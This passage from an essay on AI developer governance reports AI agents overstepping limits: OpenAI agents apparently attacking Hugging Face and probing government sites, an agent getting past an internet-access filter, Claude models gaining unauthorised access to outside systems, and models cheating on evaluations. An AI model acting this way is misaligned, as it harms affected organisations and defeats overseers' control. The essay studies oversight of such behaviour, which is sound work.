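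The third step rests on two examples, the one just described and OpenAI's 2023 crisis. By Fried and Reiter's count, only three companies have ever combined outside investors with self-appointed overseers of a mission sharply at odds with profit, and the third is Anthropic. Bosch, Mozilla and Patagonia have mission bodies but no outside investors. Two failures out of two are limited evidence, since both boards would have a crisis about 9% of the time even if each had only a 30% chance of one. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that such overseers will not always fail.

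A crisis is also much easier to see than a success. If the board saved the Waterbury factory, it did so in private, and outsiders learned of it only because the directors later described it in a lawsuit. Daily Journal's *The Ben & Jerry's and Unilever Governance Fallout and Lessons for M&A Lawyers* (2026) quotes Unilever's lawyer saying revenues grew six-fold under Unilever and more than half a billion dollars went into the social mission. He was defending Unilever rather than the board, but his figures suggest that the arrangement did not stop the business from growing.

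Fried and Reiter suggest that the Ben & Jerry's directors may have cared more about taking a stand than about succeeding, in which case they got what they wanted, at Unilever's expense. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott was unrelated to the company's historical mission of sustainability and charity, and that it broke a promise to be nonpartisan. If they are right, the board exceeded its mandate, and clearer limits on its powers might have been a better remedy than letting investors dismiss it. Fried also has a connection to the subject, because he gave expert evidence in a private arbitration related to one of these conflicts.

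Other legal scholars disagree about the remedy. Ann Lipton told Daily Journal that conflict was bound to arise because the board had no obligations to anyone else, which supports Fried and Reiter. Antony Page also thinks the conflict was predictable, but he blames the lack of clear, enforceable boundaries. Douglas Chia, a governance consultant, doubts that any contract could cover every dispute, since lawyers will find a loophole. He advises founders who want to protect a mission to keep control themselves.

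van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, gives the most direct defence of the Ben & Jerry's board. She compares ways of protecting a social mission and finds that control over board seats proved "surprisingly resilient", and much more effective than contractual promises. She also thinks the founders sealed the company's fate when they sold it. Magnum removed the directors within a year of her article. This weakens her finding about board seats but supports her view that founders who sell a company lose much of their power to protect its mission.

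The fourth step is the hardest to reconcile with the measured evidence. The nursing homes' managers answered to owners with a great deal of money at stake, and patients still died more often. Accountability to investors protects other people only to the extent that harming them costs investors money.

### What carries over to AI developers

Ben & Jerry's shows how an owner can bypass a board that it cannot outvote. Unilever controlled the money and the staff, so it could sell the Israeli business despite the board's objections. A cloud company with its own copy of a developer's model would have a similar advantage over a safety committee. The bylaw changes also suggest making the question about removal more exact by asking who can change the rules on eligibility to serve, and who can sue if they do.

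Financial pressure probably also affects safety at AI developers, as it does at airlines. The businesses are very different, but in both a manager who is short of money can save some now by accepting a risk that may never materialise.

It is much less clear that investors should be able to dismiss overseers who go too far, because an accident can do far more harm than a delay. In the earlier example, a delay costs the developer $10 billion, while an accident costs society $2 trillion but the developer only $100 billion. Apart from what customers lose by waiting, society would still gain if overseers ordered 199 needless delays for each accident they prevented, whereas a specialist investor would lose money with only ten. Investors who could dismiss overseers might therefore dismiss some who were serving the public well.

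Fried and Reiter accept that AI, unlike ice cream, could threaten humanity, and say they do not know whether society benefits from OpenAI having overseers whom investors cannot dismiss. Their warning still matters if an unpopular delay leads to a revolt that leaves the company with weaker oversight than before, in which case a needless delay costs much more than $10 billion.

Researchers also cannot measure catastrophic AI risk the way Gupta and colleagues measured deaths. Suppose each of six developers has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, and a change in ownership doubles this to 2%. Over ten years, the chance of no catastrophe is about 55% at the lower risk and 30% at the higher. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be weak evidence about which kind of ownership was safer.

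Smaller incidents are more common, and researchers could count those instead, as they do with workplace injuries. But a developer that looks harder for misbehaving models will find more of them, and may appear less safe than a careless rival. Counts would be comparable only if an outside body used the same tests at every developer.

Ownership also changes faster at AI developers than researchers can study it. Ben & Jerry's independent board went 21 years before its first public conflict with Unilever, while OpenAI's 2019 structure went four years before its crisis. Even a good study of who controlled Anthropic at the start of 2026 would have been out of date after its November listing.

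## Safety decisions compared across AI developers

Catastrophes are too rare to show which owners make AI developers safer, but outsiders can already compare what developers promise and the decisions they make when caution would put them at a disadvantage. Two organisations score the promises. The decisions are harder to score because each has several possible causes and the companies rarely disclose who made it.

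### How the ratings work

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded companies in the areas they knew best and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. No company scored above a D+ for its plans to prevent existential disasters.

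*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, another nonprofit, scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A promise to pause scores higher than a promise to consider pausing. Because the study covered only written policies, the scores do not show whether companies keep their promises. For example, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

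Ownership structure counts toward a company's score in both ratings, so using them to test whether ownership matters is partly circular. The table therefore also gives estimates without the governance part of each rating.

| Developer | Who controls its board | Index score (July 2026) | Index without governance | Framework score (2025) | Framework without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mission controller (trust) | 2.66 | 2.6 | 34% | 29% |
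| OpenAI | Mission controller (foundation) | 2.28 | 2.3 | 33% | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | Parent company's two founders | 2.01 | 2.1 | 20% | 23% |
| Meta | Founder | 1.32 | 1.3 | 21% | 23% |
| xAI | Founder | 0.65 | 0.8 | 16% | 16% |
| Microsoft | Outside shareholders | Not graded | – | 18% | 16% |

Leaving out governance hardly changes the index, but in the framework study it puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, which had earned 75% on one criterion because of its trust. OpenAI and Anthropic lead both ratings with or without governance, so credit for governance structure does not explain their lead. Among the other companies, the kind of owner makes little visible difference. Microsoft, whose outside shareholders could replace its whole board, scored 18% for its framework, between xAI's 16% and Meta's 21%.

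### How little the rankings prove

If companies' places were random, two particular companies would take the top two places among *n* with probability

2 / [*n*(*n* − 1)]

By chance alone, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places 1 time in 36 among the nine companies in the index and 1 time in 66 among the 12 in the framework study. These odds should not be multiplied together, because the index uses SaferAI's criteria and evidence for one of its six areas. They also make the result look more surprising than it is, because four of the nine companies had published no safety framework, and three of those four are Chinese companies working under different rules. Among the remaining five, Anthropic and OpenAI would take the top two places by chance 1 time in 10.

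The founders' beliefs could explain both the structures and the scores. People who fear a disaster are more likely both to put a trust or foundation above their company and to write a detailed safety policy. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the two companies are not really independent cases. Anthropic's 34% score is for a framework from May 2025, almost a year before the company announced that its trust had appointed a majority of the board.

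Scores have also changed while control stayed the same. Between the winter 2025 edition of the index and the July 2026 edition, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth under Zuckerberg's control, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh under Musk's. OpenAI, controlled by its foundation, fell from a C+ to a C. Some of these changes may reflect what companies disclosed more than what they did, because the experts worked mainly from public information and xAI did not return the institute's survey for the July edition.

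AI models rank differently depending on what a test measures. Gray Swan, a startup, launched a public tracker in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated to get a good score in 0.8% of cases, compared with 4.1% for two Anthropic models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. But two other Google models were best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the content they read, with Anthropic's models close behind.

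Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, co-founded the company. Google leads on one of the tests, which is somewhat reassuring, but a good rating for OpenAI would be more convincing from a company without that connection.

### Two decisions at Anthropic in one week

In one week of February 2026, Anthropic loosened one safety commitment and gave up a contract to keep another. Under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic had pledged to pause training more capable models if it lacked the safeguards they required. A new version of the policy took effect on 24 February without that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

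Anthropic's old pledge already made an exception for competition. Stelling and colleagues found a clause that allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a rival developed the same dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection. The rewritten policy gave competition a larger role.

Dropping the pledge cost Anthropic nothing at the time and could spare it a very expensive pause later. The old policy required the board to approve changes and consult the trust, so the trustees presumably knew about this one, but their advice is not public. They may also have been unable to stop it, since Anthropic announced only seven weeks later that trust appointees made up a majority of the board.

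Competition explains Anthropic's weaker pledge better than ownership does, although investors stood to gain from the change. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause, even though a foundation controls OpenAI and founders control the other two. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing down, provided that rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), these voluntary commitments are eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

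The other decision concerned the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, which Amodei had refused by 27 February. According to the institute, Anthropic gave up the contract over concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, academics who study how companies are organised, argue in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Pentagon Standoff Shows Why AI Company Design Matters* (2026) that legal structure helps explain the refusal. OpenAI can present a military contract as income for its foundation's charitable work. Anthropic's trust exists to govern the company, not to collect its profits, so Anthropic has to justify a contract by its mission of building safe AI. They also think the dispute suggests that investors will reserve their power to override the trust for extreme circumstances.

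This argument does not easily explain why Anthropic rewrote its pause pledge three days earlier. The company had the same trust and investors for both decisions, and a structure that made it put safety before revenue should have protected the pledge too. Perhaps Amodei and his colleagues cared more about weapons and surveillance, or expected a pause to cost far more than one contract. No public record shows the trust taking part in the refusal. Structure seems to have mattered even less over a longer period, because Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all relaxed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026.

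To enforce its limits on military use, Anthropic also has to know how the military uses its systems. In June, journalists asked Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He said he did not know how the system had been used, but that its use had not crossed the company's limits because a human had made the final decision. If the chief executive did not know, trustees who rely on the company for information were unlikely to know either.

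### Pauses, delays and a cancelled release

OpenAI stopped some of its training after it found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for models it was preparing to release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this pause lasted two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026).

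On 20 September, an agent in another training run got past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September, the company had said it would also pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer.

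Days later, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The blogger Zvi, in *AI #195*, lists its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the models already out on 19 November, at most seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra was due. OpenAI also raised $15 billion in November, so the pauses had not entirely deterred investors.

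Rosenbacke and colleagues report that, after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar incidents. It found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It had also paused for several weeks its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks.

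Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down. Zvi reports in *AI #190* that Meta released Muse Wonder in October, but it is unclear whether this was the delayed model.

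The US government imposed two other delays. In June, within days of Anthropic releasing its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. OpenAI then limited a preview of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July, about two weeks after the preview began.

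| Decision in 2026 | Main cost to the developer | Who is known to have decided | Known role of owners, trust or committee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pause pledge (24 February) | None at the time | The board, if Anthropic followed its own policy | Trust presumably consulted |
| Anthropic refuses the Pentagon's terms (by 27 February) | The contract | Amodei gave the refusal | None |
| Anthropic suspends Fable 5 (June) | Sales during the suspension | US Commerce Department | None |
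| OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 (June–July) | About two weeks of public sales | OpenAI, at the government's request | None |
| OpenAI pauses training (August) | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | OpenAI | None |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments (August) | Several weeks of that training | Anthropic | None |
| OpenAI widens its pause (September) | Training and use of its best models with tools | OpenAI | None |
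| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Up to seven weeks without a new flagship model | OpenAI | None |
| Meta delays a Muse model (by September) | A later launch | Meta; Zuckerberg could have overruled anyone | Zuckerberg is both founder and chief executive |

"None" in the last column means that no role is publicly known. The two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are still the clearest recorded use of such a committee's power. Kolter disclosed them at a trial that ended in May, so they cannot have involved the pauses or the cancelled release later in the year. Anthropic's trust has elected directors, but there is no public record of it removing one or of its directors stopping a release.

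### Oversight, caution or outside force

A developer's decision to wait could mean that independent overseers did their job, that managers chose caution themselves, or that an incident or a government left them little choice.

Outside events forced most of the delays in the table. The government ordered or requested two of them. OpenAI's training pauses followed break-ins by its own agents, and Anthropic's followed a search that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted. Managers still had some choice over how much to pause, and in September OpenAI paused much more than the run that had gone wrong. But a pause after an accident is weak evidence that a company's ownership makes it careful beforehand.

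Managers' own caution is a more plausible explanation for the Pentagon refusal. It could also explain Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in April, which came before the summer's incidents and the order on Fable 5. It probably explains Meta's delay too, since nobody at Meta could have forced Zuckerberg to wait for long. He may have been responding to his rivals' accidents, but his decision shows that a developer can delay a model without a trust, a foundation or a powerful safety committee.

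GPT-6.1 Astra is the most likely example of successful oversight. OpenAI found the problem in its own tests before the public had access to the model, and its safety committee has the power to halt a release. However, managers had just spent two months dealing with escaped agents and could easily have made the same decision without the committee telling them to.

The lack of public information about the committee's role is weak evidence about whether it intervened over GPT-6.1 Astra. Its two earlier requests became known because its chair had to testify in a lawsuit. If an observer puts the chance that the committee intervened at 50%, and thinks an intervention would become public one time in five, hearing nothing should lower that estimate only to about 44%.

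Overseers can also have influence without acting. Managers who expect the committee to block a model may withdraw it first, and to outsiders this would look the same as managers choosing caution on their own. A committee may also decide not to object to a risky release because it expects a damaging fight, and outsiders would then see no sign that anyone had doubts.

### Records that would tell the explanations apart

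The most useful public record would be a dated account of who said what before each decision. If an overseer objected while managers still planned to go ahead, and the managers then changed the plan, oversight worked. If managers proposed the delay and the overseers merely agreed, the managers deserve the credit. If neither acted until an incident or an official order, outside pressure is the better explanation.

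Rosenbacke and colleagues propose keeping a record of each safety decision, written before anyone acts on it. The record would list who supplied the evidence, who challenged the plan, who decided, and whether the decision could be undone, with the outcome added later. A supervisor would read the full record, while the public would see a summary showing who made the decision and whether anyone objected. Objectors' names would stay confidential so that junior staff could speak up safely.

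They think the most informative number is how many decisions changed after a challenge. Counting only the times an overseer stopped something could mislead, because a company that listens to early objections would need few stops. The record they propose would also cover earlier choices, such as which incidents staff class as minor. OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A record from May would show whether anyone told the safety committee.

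Changes to safety frameworks need a similar record. Stelling and colleagues complain that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily tell sensible revisions from weaker promises. If Anthropic published the advice its trustees gave on the February rewrite, it would be much clearer whether the trust had defended the pause pledge, agreed to drop it, or been overruled.

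Anthropic's listing has made it easier to find out when a director leaves, because American listed companies must generally report a director's departure within four business days. The trust therefore could not secretly dismiss a director who refused to delay a model, though it could still threaten to do so without the public finding out.

### Evidence since Anthropic's listing

On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe. He compared AI progress to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and suggested driving at 90. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) sets this beside METR's finding that Anthropic develops its systems about twice as fast as it did a year ago. On Amodei's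 scale, doubling the original 60 would give 120 miles an hour, though METR may not have been measuring quite the same thing.

The promise doesn't specify a threshold or who will decide. If the trust's directors tried to enforce it against the founders' wishes, the founders and staff might resist. Roberto Tallarita, who studied universal owners, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over delaying a model by a couple of months. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that dissolving the trust would require the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote among shareholders with voting rights. One founder who sided with the trustees could therefore prevent the trust from being dissolved, though the others might find another way to weaken it.

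Employees would have a strong financial reason to join such an alliance. NPR puts the combined stake of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at $232 billion, or about $44 million each on average. Non-founders could sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, so most of their wealth still depends on the share price. If a delay cut the price by 5%, the average employee would lose about $2 million on paper.

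*Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) suggests that investors should check whether the authority to pause a release still holds after a missed revenue target. Once Anthropic publishes quarterly results, outsiders will be able to compare the dates of its safety delays with how close it was to missing forecasts, as Caskey and Ozel did with workplace injuries. If Anthropic delays models only in quarters when it is well ahead of forecasts, its overseers' authority probably depends on revenue, whatever its charter allows them to do.
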